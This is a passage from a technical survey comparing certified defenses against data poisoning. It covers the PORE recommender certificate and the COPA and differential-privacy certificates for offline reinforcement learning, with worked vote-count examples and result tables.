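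The defense takes much more computing time. Training 100,000 base recommenders on groups of 200 means processing each of the 943 users' ratings about 21,000 times, though the defender can train the recommenders in parallel. Far fewer would be enough for good recommendations; the large number mainly tightens the estimates behind the certificate. For MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 base recommenders, using only IR and groups of 5,000 users, and still obtained certified scores above zero.

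Certified precision, recall and F1 all fall as the number of fake users grows. The two base algorithms gave similar results, except that BPR had higher certified precision on MovieLens-1M. Larger groups of users raised the certified scores when there were few fake users, but the scores fell faster as that number grew, because a larger group is more likely to include a fake user. Letting each base recommender vote for more items had a similar effect.

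The theorem also limits r. If each base recommender votes for one item, r must be less than (N + 1) times the share of the user's base recommenders that were trained without fake users. For lists of ten and the default groups, the limits are as follows.

| Fake users | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible r, MovieLens-100k (groups of 200) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
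| Highest possible r, MovieLens-1M (groups of 500) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The ceilings assume the best case, in which the clean votes are spread evenly over r items in the chosen set and no item outside the set gets any, so the values for real users will usually be lower. On MovieLens-100k, the default settings cannot certify any item for any user against 11 fake users, who would make up little more than 1% of the accounts. Groups of 50 would raise the ceiling for ten fake users from 1 to 6, but each base recommender would then train on only 50 users.

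Jia and colleagues suggest two ways to improve these numbers. The first is to limit how many ratings the proof allows each fake user. Real users in MovieLens-100k rate about 106 films on average, far fewer than the proof now allows, and a platform could easily spot an account that rated everything. The second is to use knowledge of the base algorithm, which the present proof ignores. This may help, because *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found that common nearest-neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable to manipulation while a class of linear methods is relatively robust.

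The certified scores were substantially higher than those from Jia, Cao and Gong's earlier bagging certificate for classifiers, which Jia and colleagues adapted by treating each item as a label. On MovieLens-10M, the adapted certificate fell to zero with one fake user. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to their joint treatment of outsiders, but there seems to be a second cause. One fake user appears in almost the same share of groups as any genuine user, and the classifier theorem requires an item to lead by about twice that share. No item can lead by that much, because its votes for a genuine user come only from the groups that contain that user. The adapted certificate would therefore fail against one fake user even if all the genuine user's base recommenders agreed.

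### An attacker who promotes one item

PORE addresses untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. Many attackers, such as a seller who wants one product on as many lists as possible, would rather promote a particular item. If nine of ten items survive, the attacker may still control the tenth place, which is enough for the seller. Up to N − r places are open to the attacker on each user's list, and the same item could fill one of them on every list.

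Fake users can promote an item with little effect on a recommender's overall quality. In one comparison in *Robust Recommender System*, an attack on a news recommender changed its overall ranking score by only about 3%. The promoted item's own ranking score, usually close to zero without an attack, reached 0.055. A defense that trains the model against small changes to its parameters reduced this to 0.006, without any guarantee for other attacks. An attacker can also target particular users, and an average over all users could hide this. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that some users need more fake accounts than others before the item reaches them, and describes an attack that takes this into account.

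Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work, where they would like an upper bound on the number of genuine users who see the promoted item. Their theorem already gives a simple version of this bound, because the defender may choose any set of items. If the set is every item except the promoted one, then r = N proves that the promoted item is not recommended to a user. This holds when the Nth-strongest other item has more clean votes than the promoted item could reach with all the poisoned votes. The upper bound is the number of genuine users for whom this condition fails.

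In the example with items A to F, the attacker could give a previously unknown item 21 votes. That is enough to beat C and enter a list of three, but not a list of two, because B has 25 votes.

This test fails for every user on MovieLens-100k with the default settings. The tenth item on a list can have at most 10 of every 100 clean votes, while a single fake user controls about 27 votes for every 100 clean ones. If each base recommender voted for ten items instead, each of the ten could receive all 100 clean votes, but the certificate would still cover at most two fake users, because three would control about 103 votes. Certifying that one item stays off a list is harder than certifying that a few good items stay on it, because the attacker can put every poisoned vote behind the same item.

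An older guarantee, from *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008), deals with promotion more directly. The recommender gives each new account very little influence. When an account rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for another user. If that user later rates the item, the system can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Accounts that improve predictions gain influence, and an account can do no more harm than the good it has already done, plus a small starting allowance. The total damage from a given number of fake accounts therefore stays below a limit that the defender chooses. Damage means added prediction error, so raising the prediction for a poor item counts.

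Resnick and Sami also proved that any system with a guarantee of this kind must ignore some useful ratings from every genuine user, because at first it cannot distinguish an informed newcomer from someone who rates at random. It has to ignore more of them to withstand more fake accounts, and no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number. Their guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker might still use ratings to mislead later predictions. Their result qualifies the claim by Jia and colleagues that PORE is the first provably robust recommender, although PORE differs by certifying the contents of a list and working with any base algorithm.

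### Certified recommenders since 2023

Few certified defenses have followed. The closest appears to be *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which certifies models that learn from graphs against attackers who inject new nodes. A recommender can represent users and items as nodes and ratings as links, so a fake user is an injected node. The section on certification in *Robust Recommender System* covers only a method for factorization machines, models that predict ratings from pairs of features. That method limits how far changes to an input can move a trained model's prediction, so it does not address poisoning.

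*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical guarantee that, under normal conditions, the amount of unwanted content recommended stays below a chosen level. The method relies on simple feedback from users, which fake users could falsify.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no certificate against poisoning for recommenders built on language models. Defenses for these systems mostly try to find or remove suspicious data. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defense that trains a language model on artificially poisoned item titles so that it can flag abnormal ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) proposes using information about which items usually occur together to clean a user's history, since attackers tend to insert items that do not fit.

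PORE would be difficult to apply to such a system even with enough computing power to train thousands of base recommenders. Language models also read item titles and descriptions, which sellers often write themselves. Dividing the users into groups does not divide these texts, so one poisoned description could reach every base recommender that considers the item. The base recommenders would probably also share a pretrained model, which leaves the same gap in the guarantee as the shared encoder in text classification.

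## Offline reinforcement learning: voting on actions and bounding the reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. At each step, it receives the current state, such as the picture on a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state that depends on the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Training searches for a policy that earns a high total reward over an episode, which ends when the game does or after a fixed number of steps (the horizon).

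Agents often learn by trial and error, which can be dangerous in a hospital or on a motorway. In offline reinforcement learning, the developer instead trains the policy entirely on recorded trajectories. Other people or programs made these recordings, and the developer may know little about them, so an attacker may be able to poison them. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that reduces how well the recordings cover the sequences of decisions a policy will face. According to its analysis, poor coverage of sequences can exponentially increase the bound on a policy's estimation errors.

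COPA, Wu and colleagues' certified defense for this setting, assumes an attacker who can add, delete or replace whole trajectories. The attacker can put any states, actions and rewards in a new trajectory, but cannot tamper with the environment in which the agent later acts. As before, a replacement counts as two changes.

COPA offers two guarantees. The first, per-state action stability, means that the policy picks the same action in a given state after any attack of up to k changes. This suits decisions that must not go wrong, such as braking for a pedestrian. The second is a lower bound on the total reward of an episode after any such attack. A changed action may do no harm, as when someone waits a moment before crossing a road, so the reward bound is often closer to what a user cares about.

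### Voting on one state or several

As with classifiers, the defender uses a hash to assign each trajectory to a shard, then trains one base policy on each shard. For video games, Wu and colleagues used the sum of all pixel values in the trajectory's frames as the hash. When the agent acts, every base policy votes for an action.

The simplest rule, PARL (Per-State Partition Aggregation), selects the action with the most votes in the current state. Its certified radius comes from the usual margin condition, with actions in place of labels.

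However, the margin may be small where the action matters most. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A wrong move usually does little harm while the ball is flying away, but loses the ball if it comes just as the ball arrives. Wu and colleagues use the term "bottleneck states" for states where the base models disagree and an attacker can easily change the action. An attacker who changes the action only in these states may still ruin the game.

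Their second rule, TPARL (Temporal Partition Aggregation), adds up the votes over a fixed number of recent states, including the current one. In some tasks the right action rarely changes from one step to the next, so a clear vote a moment ago is evidence about what to do now.

In the following example, adapted from one by Wu and colleagues, six base models choose between moving forward and waiting. Ties go to "forward".

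| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for "forward" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Votes for "wait" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

At step 7, PARL picks "forward" only because of the tie-breaking rule. Poisoning one base model is enough to change the action, so the radius is 0. TPARL with a window of seven counts the votes from steps 1 to 7, which gives "forward" a lead of 36 to 6.

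However, poisoning one base model can now change seven votes instead of one. Three of the six base models cast all seven votes for "forward", and flipping all the votes of one of them narrows the gap by 14. After the attacker flips two of these models, "forward" still leads by 22 to 20. Flipping the third would reverse the result, so the radius is 2.

A longer window also gives the attacker more votes, so it helps only if the neighbouring states have wider margins. The radius is roughly half the average margin per state in the window, which here is 30/7, or about 4.3. A window therefore tends to raise the radius at states with narrower margins than their neighbours and lower it at states with wider ones.

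The exact radius can be slightly larger than this rule gives, because a base model that already voted for the runner-up has fewer votes to change. Suppose three base models each vote "forward" four times and "wait" once, so the count over five steps is 12 to 3. Poisoning one model can change only its four "forward" votes, which narrows the gap by 8 and leaves "forward" ahead by 8 to 7, so the radius is 1. The simpler rule assumes that one poisoned model can narrow the gap by 10, which would be enough to overturn the lead of 9. The TPARL certificate therefore calculates how far each base model could narrow the gap, and assumes that the attacker poisons the most damaging ones first. It repeats this for every rival action and keeps the smallest result.

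A fixed window requires the defender to know in advance how many steps to look back. The third rule, DPARL (Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation), instead chooses a window at each step, up to a maximum length, that gives the largest average margin per state. With a maximum of eight, DPARL would use all eight steps in the example, where "forward" leads by 42 to 6, an average margin of 4.5.

Poisoned votes can also change the action by changing which window the rule selects. If two base models that always voted "forward" now always vote "wait", "forward" still leads over eight steps, by 26 to 22, but the average margin drops to 0.5. At step 7 alone, "wait" leads by 5 to 1, a margin of 4, so DPARL switches to the one-step window and waits. DPARL's radius is therefore 1, although a fixed window of eight steps would have withstood two poisoned models.

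### Why stable actions do not settle the reward

Suppose the defender runs the policy for one episode and computes the radius at every step. If the environment is deterministic and every radius is at least k, then no attack of k changes can affect the episode. The first action stays the same, so the agent reaches the same second state, the action there also stays the same, and so on to the end. The episode's reward is therefore certified too.

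A single weak state is enough to break this argument. Suppose the radius is 12 at 999 of 1,000 steps and 2 at the other. An attack with three changes may alter the action at that step and lead the agent into a state that never came up in the original episode. The certificates for later steps still hold for the states they describe, but the agent may never reach those states. In the new states, the base models may disagree so much that the same three changes can alter the next action too. The clean policy may also perform poorly there because the recordings contain few similar states. The same problem arises for a language model that writes one token at a time.

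A policy can be stable at 99.9% of the steps in an episode without any guarantee about the reward. It can also be unstable at many steps and still earn nearly the same reward, if the alternative actions are about as good. To bound the reward, the defender has to determine what happens after the changed actions.

### Searching every path an attacker could force

COPA does this with a tree search. At each state, the search needs a list of the actions that an attacker with k changes could cause. For PARL, this list depends only on the vote counts. The attacker's best way to make a particular action win is to switch k votes to it from the rivals that would otherwise beat it. The action then has its original votes plus k. It wins if removing those k votes from its rivals leaves each of them below that total, or level with it if the tie-breaking rule favours the promoted action.

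Wu and colleagues give an example with 20 base models in which the attacker can change five votes. Suppose 10 models vote for "forward", 9 for "wait" and 1 for "back", and "back" loses all ties. The attacker could raise "back" to 6 votes, but it would win only if "forward" and "wait" both fell to 5 or fewer. That would require taking five votes from "forward" and four from "wait", so the attacker cannot make "back" win. A check that compared "back" with "forward" alone would wrongly treat this as possible, because moving five votes from "forward" to "back" puts "back" ahead by 6 to 5. The certificate for recommendation lists also avoids this mistake of counting one poisoned vote against several rivals.

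The search begins with k = 0, where the only possible path is the clean episode. It then finds the smallest k at which some state along that path gains another possible action. It takes that action, observes the new state and follows every action possible there at the same k, continuing until each path ends. The lowest total reward on any path is the certified bound for that k. The search then moves to the next k that opens a new branch.

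Suppose the clean episode earns a reward of 4, three changes open a path that earns 3, and five changes open a path that earns 1. The certified reward is then 4 for up to two changes, 3 for three or four changes, and 1 from five changes until another branch opens. If rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a path once its reward reaches the lowest total among the finished paths, because the path's total can't fall.

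Even so, the tree can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Two possible actions at every step produce about a billion paths after 30 steps and about 4 × 10²² after 75. The real trees are much smaller when k is small, because many states then allow only one action, but they gain branches as k increases. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the reward bounds to the first 400 steps of the Atari game Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout. The default episode lengths are 2,000 and 600 steps respectively, according to *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025).

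The bound is valid, but it can be lower than the lowest reward an attack could actually cause. This happens because the search computes the possible actions separately at each state, as if the attacker could choose new shards to poison at every step. A real attacker has to choose them before training.

For example, suppose the attacker can poison one of six base models and wants the Breakout paddle to go left twice in a row. In the first state, models 1 to 3 vote to stay, while models 4, 5 and 6 vote to go left, go right and launch the ball. In the second state, the two groups swap votes. Left wins ties, so moving one vote from "stay" to "left" changes the action in either state. To do this, the attacker would have to poison one of models 1 to 3 for the first state and one of models 4 to 6 for the second. Poisoning a single model can't do both, but the tree still includes the path on which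 the paddle goes left twice, and the reward on that path may set the bound.

### How exact the certificates are

A certificate is tight if it cannot be improved without further assumptions about the base models. Wu and colleagues obtained the following results. The last column concerns the list of possible actions that the reward search uses at each state.

| Voting rule | Radius for the action in one state | Smallest correct list of possible actions |
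|---|---|---|
| PARL (current state) | Tight | Tight |
| TPARL (fixed window) | Tight | NP-complete to compute |
| DPARL (chosen window) | Open | Open |

COPA describes its reward certificate for PARL as tight, but the proof covers only the list of possible actions at a single state. It shows that for every action on the list, some attack within the budget makes the policy choose it. The reward bound can still be loose, as in the Breakout example, where each action is possible by itself but the combination isn't.

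The tightness proofs also rely on a learner that is unusually easy to manipulate. It memorizes its training data and copies the action that earned the highest reward in the most similar state, so an attacker can control it fully by adding one fake trajectory with an enormous reward. One trajectory among the roughly 2,400 in a Freeway shard may have far less effect on a real training algorithm. The guarantees are tight in the sense that vote counts alone can't support stronger ones, but it might still be possible to prove stronger ones using facts about the training algorithm.

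The difficulty with TPARL comes from set cover, the problem of picking a few sets that together contain every item on a list. To make a particular action win, the attacker has to take votes from every action ahead of it. Over a window of several steps, one base model may have voted for several of these actions, and poisoning it takes votes from all of them. The attacker therefore needs a small group of base models whose votes together cover all the actions ahead. Wu and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

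PARL doesn't have this problem because each base model votes for only one action in a state, so counting votes is enough. The TPARL radius is also easy to compute, because an attacker can change the chosen action by getting any one rival past the winner, and each rival can be checked separately.

Wu and colleagues take the NP-completeness result as a sign of robustness, since it means the best targeted attack on TPARL is hard to find. That seems only mildly reassuring, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows, and a real attacker can settle for an attack that is good enough. The result also creates a practical problem for the defender, who needs a list of the actions an attacker can force for the reward search. COPA instead checks whether an action could beat each rival separately. This list includes every action the attacker can force, but may also include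 some the attacker cannot, which can lower the reward bound further.

### Results on two games and a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulator called Highway. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road and mostly moves forward, stopping now and then to avoid traffic. They trained the base models with three standard algorithms. DQN estimates the average future reward of each action, while QR-DQN and C51 estimate the whole distribution of possible rewards. They split the data into 30 or 50 shards, and for Highway also into 100.

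The table gives the results for DQN with 50 shards, a window of four steps for TPARL and a window of up to five steps for DPARL. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of at most 1,000 steps in the Atari games and 30 in Highway. Wu and colleagues trained the single policy on all the data, without voting.

| Environment | Measure | Single policy | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Reward without attack | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 | 11.90 |
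| Freeway | Average certified radius | none | 16.78 | 17.16 | 16.88 |
| Breakout | Reward without attack | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 | 45.00 |
| Breakout | Average certified radius | none | 2.07 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Highway | Reward without attack | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 | 22.51 |
| Highway | Average certified radius | none | 7.16 | 6.27 | 6.32 |

With 50 shards, the radius cannot exceed 25. Freeway's average radius is fairly close to that limit, but Breakout's is far below it. A radius of 2 covers two added trajectories or one replacement among Breakout's 209,049 trajectories. Even a radius of 25 would be only about 0.01% of the Breakout data and 0.02% of Freeway's 121,892 trajectories.

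Wu and colleagues also plot the stability ratio, which is the share of steps in an episode whose radius is at least k. The averages in the table limit what this ratio can be. Under PARL, at least 48% of the steps in Freeway must have a radius of ten or more for the average to reach 16.78, while at most 21% of the steps in Breakout can have a radius that large.

These figures depend on the game, the data and the training. When Liu and colleagues reran PARL with 50 shards on much smaller datasets, the average radius for DQN was 10.1 in Freeway and 6.6 in Breakout.

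Voting over a window helped only in Freeway, and only slightly. The largest improvement there with 50 shards was for C51, where DPARL raised the average radius from 16.82 to 17.61. In Breakout, TPARL cut the reward by three quarters compared with PARL and slightly lowered the radius. In Highway, it more than halved the reward. Wu and colleagues explain this by how often the right action changes. A driver on a busy road has to react at once, and a policy that still counts votes from three steps ago will often react too late. PARL changed its action at 56% of the steps in Highway, compared with 26% for TPARL.

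This fits poorly with the original purpose of the windows, which Wu and colleagues introduced to protect bottleneck states. They say Freeway has very few of these states, while Breakout has obvious ones. A window works best when the right action is the same in the neighbouring states as in the current one, and in Breakout it often isn't when the ball reaches the paddle.

Increasing the number of shards from 30 to 50 raised the average radius under PARL with DQN from 9.90 to 16.78 in Freeway, from 1.08 to 2.07 in Breakout and from 4.38 to 7.16 in Highway. The reward without an attack did not fall in any of the three. By contrast, using more shards soon weakened the base models on the photographs that Levine and Feizi tested. The game datasets are so large that each shard still contains thousands of trajectories, so even more shards might have helped. Voting seems to have reduced the reward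 only slightly in Freeway and not at all in Highway under PARL. The effect in Breakout is hard to tell because the single policy's reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 117.

The choice of training algorithm made less difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that QR-DQN and C51 are usually more robust than DQN, but the average radii only partly support this. With PARL and 50 shards in Highway, C51 reached an average radius of 7.95, while QR-DQN reached 6.52, below DQN. In Freeway, the three algorithms were almost equal.

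Voting also makes the agent slower. An episode of Freeway took 79 seconds under DPARL with 50 base models, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy. This slowdown may be acceptable in a game but could be a problem in a self-driving car.

The reward bounds cover much less play than these averages do. Without an attack, the Freeway policy under PARL earned a reward of 4 in its 400 steps, and the Breakout policy earned 2 in its 75 steps. Both policies had little reward to lose, and the bounds don't cover the later parts of either game. The Highway results are more informative because the search covered the complete 30-step episode, in which the policy earned 28.31 without an attack.

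Freeway again tolerated larger attacks than Breakout and Highway. According to Liu and colleagues, COPA still certifies at least half of the Freeway reward for attacks on up to 0.008% of the trajectories, which would be about ten. Both kinds of window gave consistently higher reward bounds than PARL in Freeway, but not in Breakout or Highway. DPARL sometimes had lower bounds than TPARL. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker may be able to manipulate DPARL's choice of window, or that the real worst case may be better than the bound because the DPARL certificate is less exact.

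### What the reward bound requires

Voting works only if base models can agree on exactly the same action, so COPA needs a short list of discrete actions. If the action were a steering angle, votes for 3.1 and 3.2 degrees would count as different actions, although the car would behave almost identically.

The tree search also needs a simulator, because the defender has to put the environment into a chosen state, take a changed action and observe the result, perhaps millions of times. This is easy with an Atari game, but developers often use offline reinforcement learning because they can't experiment freely. A doctor, for example, can't return a patient to an earlier condition to see what a different drug would have done. The action certificate needs only an observed state and the base models' votes on it.

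A defender who does have a simulator and the final dataset may not need the bound to know how the policy performs. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, running the trained policy once gives its exact reward, whether or not the data are poisoned. The bound also covers the policies that slightly different data would have produced. This is useful for judging a training method before the data are complete, or when a company keeps adding recordings and retraining.

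If the environment involves chance, the same action can lead to many states, and the current search doesn't cover them. For future work, Wu and colleagues propose taking each action repeatedly from the same state to find the likely outcomes, which would give a bound that holds with high probability. This would make the tree even larger, since each action would open several branches.

Each bound also applies to only one starting state. A bound for an episode that begins with the ball on the left doesn't apply when the ball starts on the right, so the defender would have to repeat the search for every starting position. Liu and colleagues object that COPA therefore certifies specific, repeatable episodes, while reinforcement learning usually aims for a high expected reward over all the episodes a policy may encounter.

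## Offline reinforcement learning: training with noise instead of voting

Liu and colleagues propose a defense that bounds a policy's expected reward instead of the reward of one repeatable episode. The defender trains 50 policies without dividing the data into shards. Each policy may learn from all the data, so one poisoned trajectory can influence every policy, but random noise added during training masks most of the effect of any single record. The defense uses the mathematics of differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop published statistics and models from revealing whose data went into them.

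### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Suppose a hospital publishes a model trained on patient records. If the model would have come out almost the same without one patient's record, nobody can learn much about that patient from it. Differential privacy gives "almost the same" an exact meaning. The training has to involve chance, so that each dataset leads to a range of possible models with different probabilities. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one change and any set S of possible results,

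Pr[result of D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result of D′ is in S] + δ.

The number ε limits the factor by which one change can raise a probability, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both were zero, the data would have no effect and the model could not learn.

The same inequality holds for every pair of such datasets, including pairs in which an attacker wrote the changed record, so it also limits the effect of poisoning. It applies to anything the trained policy later does. Suppose a driving policy trained on clean data crashes on 1% of trips. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, poisoning can raise the crash rate to at most about 1.75% (1.65 × 1% + 0.1%).

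For an attack with two changes, the defender applies the inequality twice, which gives a factor of e^(2ε) and an allowance of (e^ε + 1)δ. If ε is 0.05 for one change, it is 0.5 for ten changes, and δ grows about thirteenfold. Below, ε and δ refer to the whole poisoning budget.

### Trajectories and transitions

In ordinary training, a program repeatedly draws a small batch of records and adjusts the model to fit them better. Private training limits how large an adjustment any one record can cause, then adds random noise. At a noise level of 2.0, the standard deviation of the noise is twice that limit. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but usually makes the policy worse.

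Liu and colleagues consider two attackers and define "one record" differently for each. An attacker who interferes during recording can change what happens in the rest of an episode, so one change means one trajectory, however many of its steps differ. An attacker who edits the stored data afterwards can alter a single transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state), so one change means one transition. COPA covers only changes to trajectories and counts a replacement as two changes, whereas Liu and colleagues count it as one.

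The defender has to choose before training between a guarantee for transitions and one for trajectories. To provide the first, the program limits the effect of each transition in a batch. To provide the second, it trains a temporary copy of the policy on each sampled trajectory, limits how far that copy can move from the original, and averages the movements before adding noise. A training method that provides both guarantees is future work.

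The trajectory guarantee seems the better choice in most cases. A Freeway trajectory in these experiments has about 2,000 transitions, so a certificate for 145 changed transitions does not cover even one completely rewritten trajectory. A certificate for 50 trajectories, however, also covers any 50 edited transitions, since they lie in at most 50 trajectories.

### Deriving the reward bound

Let J be the expected total reward of a policy trained on the original data, and suppose the reward of a game always lies between 0 and b. The expected reward equals the area under the curve that shows, for each value t, the probability that the reward exceeds t. Differential privacy limits how far an attacker can lower this curve at any point:

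Pr[original reward > t] ≤ e^ε × Pr[poisoned reward > t] + δ.

Adding up both sides over all t from 0 to b gives J ≤ e^ε × (poisoned J) + bδ, and rearranging gives

poisoned J ≥ e^(−ε) × (J − bδ).

Suppose J is 16.6, b is 40, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001. The expected reward after poisoning is then at least 0.607 × (16.6 − 0.04), or about 10.0. If ε rises to 1, the bound falls to about 6.1. The bound is half the original reward when ε is about 0.69.

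If rewards can be negative, the defender bounds gains and losses separately. Poisoning can shrink the expected gains by a factor of at most e^ε and enlarge the expected losses by at most the same factor, apart from the allowance for δ.

The proof does not depend on individual actions or the path of an episode, so it allows continuous actions, such as steering angles. It also allows environments that involve chance, because J already averages over the possible outcomes. COPA's tree search allows neither. The defender still has to run the policies many times to measure J, but does not need to start them from a specially prepared state. This is easier than searching every path, but a hospital, for example, could hardly test 50 policies on its patients.

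For their main results, Liu and colleagues use a variant called Rényi differential privacy. Instead of capping a ratio of probabilities with rare exceptions, it limits an average of powers of that ratio. A number α, greater than 1, sets the power. The reward bound becomes

poisoned J ≥ e^(−ε) × J × (J/b)^(1/(α−1)).

With the same J, b and ε and an α of 10, this gives about 9.1. The two examples do not show which variant is better, because ε has a different meaning in this formula. In the experiments, the Rényi version does better. It bounds the privacy lost over many noisy training steps much more tightly. For Freeway at noise level 2.0, it certifies actions against an average of 58.7 changed trajectories, compared with 0.7 for the standard version.

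### Certifying an action

The defender can also certify the action in a given state. All 50 policies vote, and the defender treats them as a sample of all the policies that the random training could have produced. The proof does not rely on counting how many of the 50 an attacker could change, since the poison may affect them all.

Let p1 be the share of those possible policies that choose the leading action, and p2 the share that choose its strongest rival. Poisoning can lower p1 no further than e^(−ε)(p1 − δ) and raise p2 no higher than e^ε × p2 + δ. If the first bound is still larger than the second, the leading action stays the most likely choice.

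With only 50 policies, the defender can't know p1 and p2 exactly. In a game with three actions, even a unanimous vote shows with 99.9% confidence only that p1 is at least about 85% and p2 at most about 15%. If δ is negligible, that is enough to certify the action for ε up to about 0.87. If all the remaining votes go to one rival, the leading action needs roughly three quarters of the votes to get any certificate. COPA would give a 38 to 12 vote a radius of at least 12, because its proof has no sampling error.

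The 99.9% confidence applies to one state at a time. A claim about every state in a 2,000-step episode would need stricter estimates, like those PORE used to cover all users and items at once. The action certificate still requires a short list of actions, as COPA does.

### Results on Freeway, Breakout and Half Cheetah

Liu and colleagues used two million transitions per game, which made up 976 trajectories for Freeway, 3,648 for Breakout and 2,000 for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions. They estimated J from ten games with each of the 50 policies. To compare with COPA, they ran its simplest voting rule on the same data, split into 50 shards.

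The table shows the results for DQN. The radii are averages over the states in the test games.

| Game | Training | Reward without attack | Radius in transitions | Radius in trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway | Noise 1.0 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise 2.0 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise 3.0 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | not covered | 10.1 |
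| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout | Noise 1.0 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise 2.0 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | not covered | 6.6 |

The fairest comparison is between policies that earn about the same reward. On Freeway, noise level 2.0 gives nearly six times COPA's average radius at a slightly higher reward, though both methods earn almost a fifth less reward than training without noise. On Breakout, the matching noise level is 1.5, and the advantage is smaller, with an average radius of 7.6 against COPA's 6.6. The advantage grows if the attacker replaces trajectories, because 6.6 changes in COPA's units cover only about three replacements.

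The small datasets may also have weakened COPA's results. The 976 Freeway trajectories were split into 50 shards, so each base model learned from about 20 trajectories. In the original experiments, each base model learned from about 2,400, and the average radius was 16.78. But more data would probably help private training too, since each trajectory would then appear in a smaller share of the batches.

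The largest radius in any state was 66 trajectories for Freeway at noise level 2.0, compared with 13 for COPA, and 99 for Breakout at noise level 1.5, compared with 25 for COPA. Liu and colleagues call this a fivefold improvement and suggest that these strongly certified states are typically the critical moments of a game. That suggestion conflicts with Wu and colleagues' description of bottleneck states, which fits the Breakout averages better, since an average of 7.6 means that at most 8% of the steps can have a radius as high as 99.

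The choice of training algorithm matters more with noise than with voting. On Breakout, C51 earned 389.3 without noise, slightly more than DQN. At noise level 2.0, C51 earned only 102.7, while DQN earned 268.4. DQN also had clearly larger radii on Freeway, where the two had been almost equal under voting.

COPA can't handle Half Cheetah, so there is no comparison for that game. Policies trained without noise scored 96.47, and noise levels of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 reduced this to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4. Liu and colleagues then attacked the policies trained at noise level 2.0 by altering the rewards in some trajectories.

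| Trajectories poisoned | Certified expected reward | Average with random rewards | Average with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.76 | 79.73 | 68.49 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.17 | 75.94 | 60.97 |

The attacks did much less damage than the certificate allows for. Part of the gap may exist because the attacks changed only the rewards, not the states or actions. The rest may exist because the proof assumes that every poisoned trajectory has the largest effect the noise could hide.

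### 7.17% against 0.008%

Liu and colleagues report that their method certifies at least half of the Freeway reward with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. For Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%.

These percentages can't refer to the same datasets. In a Freeway dataset of 976 trajectories, 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The figure fits the 121,892 trajectories that Wu and colleagues used, and the Breakout figure also makes sense only for their larger dataset.

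| Game | Method | Share poisoned | Trajectories in the dataset | Number poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Noise | 7.17% | 976 | 70 |
| Freeway | COPA | 0.008% | 121,892 (inferred) | about 10 |
| Breakout | Noise | 2.05% | 3,648 | 75 |
| Breakout | COPA | 0.0075% | 209,049 (inferred) | about 16 |

If this reading is right, the noise-based method covers about seven times as many poisoned Freeway trajectories as COPA. The ratio between their percentages is about 900 because COPA's dataset was also 125 times larger. The number of shards limits COPA's action radius, so if that number is fixed, the percentage of poisoned trajectories it covers shrinks as the dataset grows. Percentages would be the fairer measure if private training tolerated proportionally more poison in a larger dataset, but these experiments don't test that. As before, COPA's ten changes cover only five replacements,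 which widens the gap.

The two bounds also concern different quantities. COPA certifies the reward of one exact, shortened episode, and the most it could certify was a reward of 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout. Liu and colleagues certify an average over full-length games, with 99.9% confidence, so half of their 16.6 is hard to compare with half of COPA's 5. Training with noise also lowered the starting reward to 16.6, and half of that, 8.3, is only 41% of what training without noise earned.

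The 7% applies only to whole trajectories. For the same certified reward, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could change about ten times as many transitions as trajectories, which would be around 700 of Freeway's two million transitions, or 0.035%. Zhou and colleagues report that their attack on offline reinforcement learning cut performance by 90% after poisoning 1% of a dataset. On Freeway, 1% of the transitions would be 20,000. The trajectory certificate would cover them if they all lay in 70 or fewer trajectories, but neither certificate would cover them if the attacker spread them across the whole dataset.

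### Ten games from each of 50 policies

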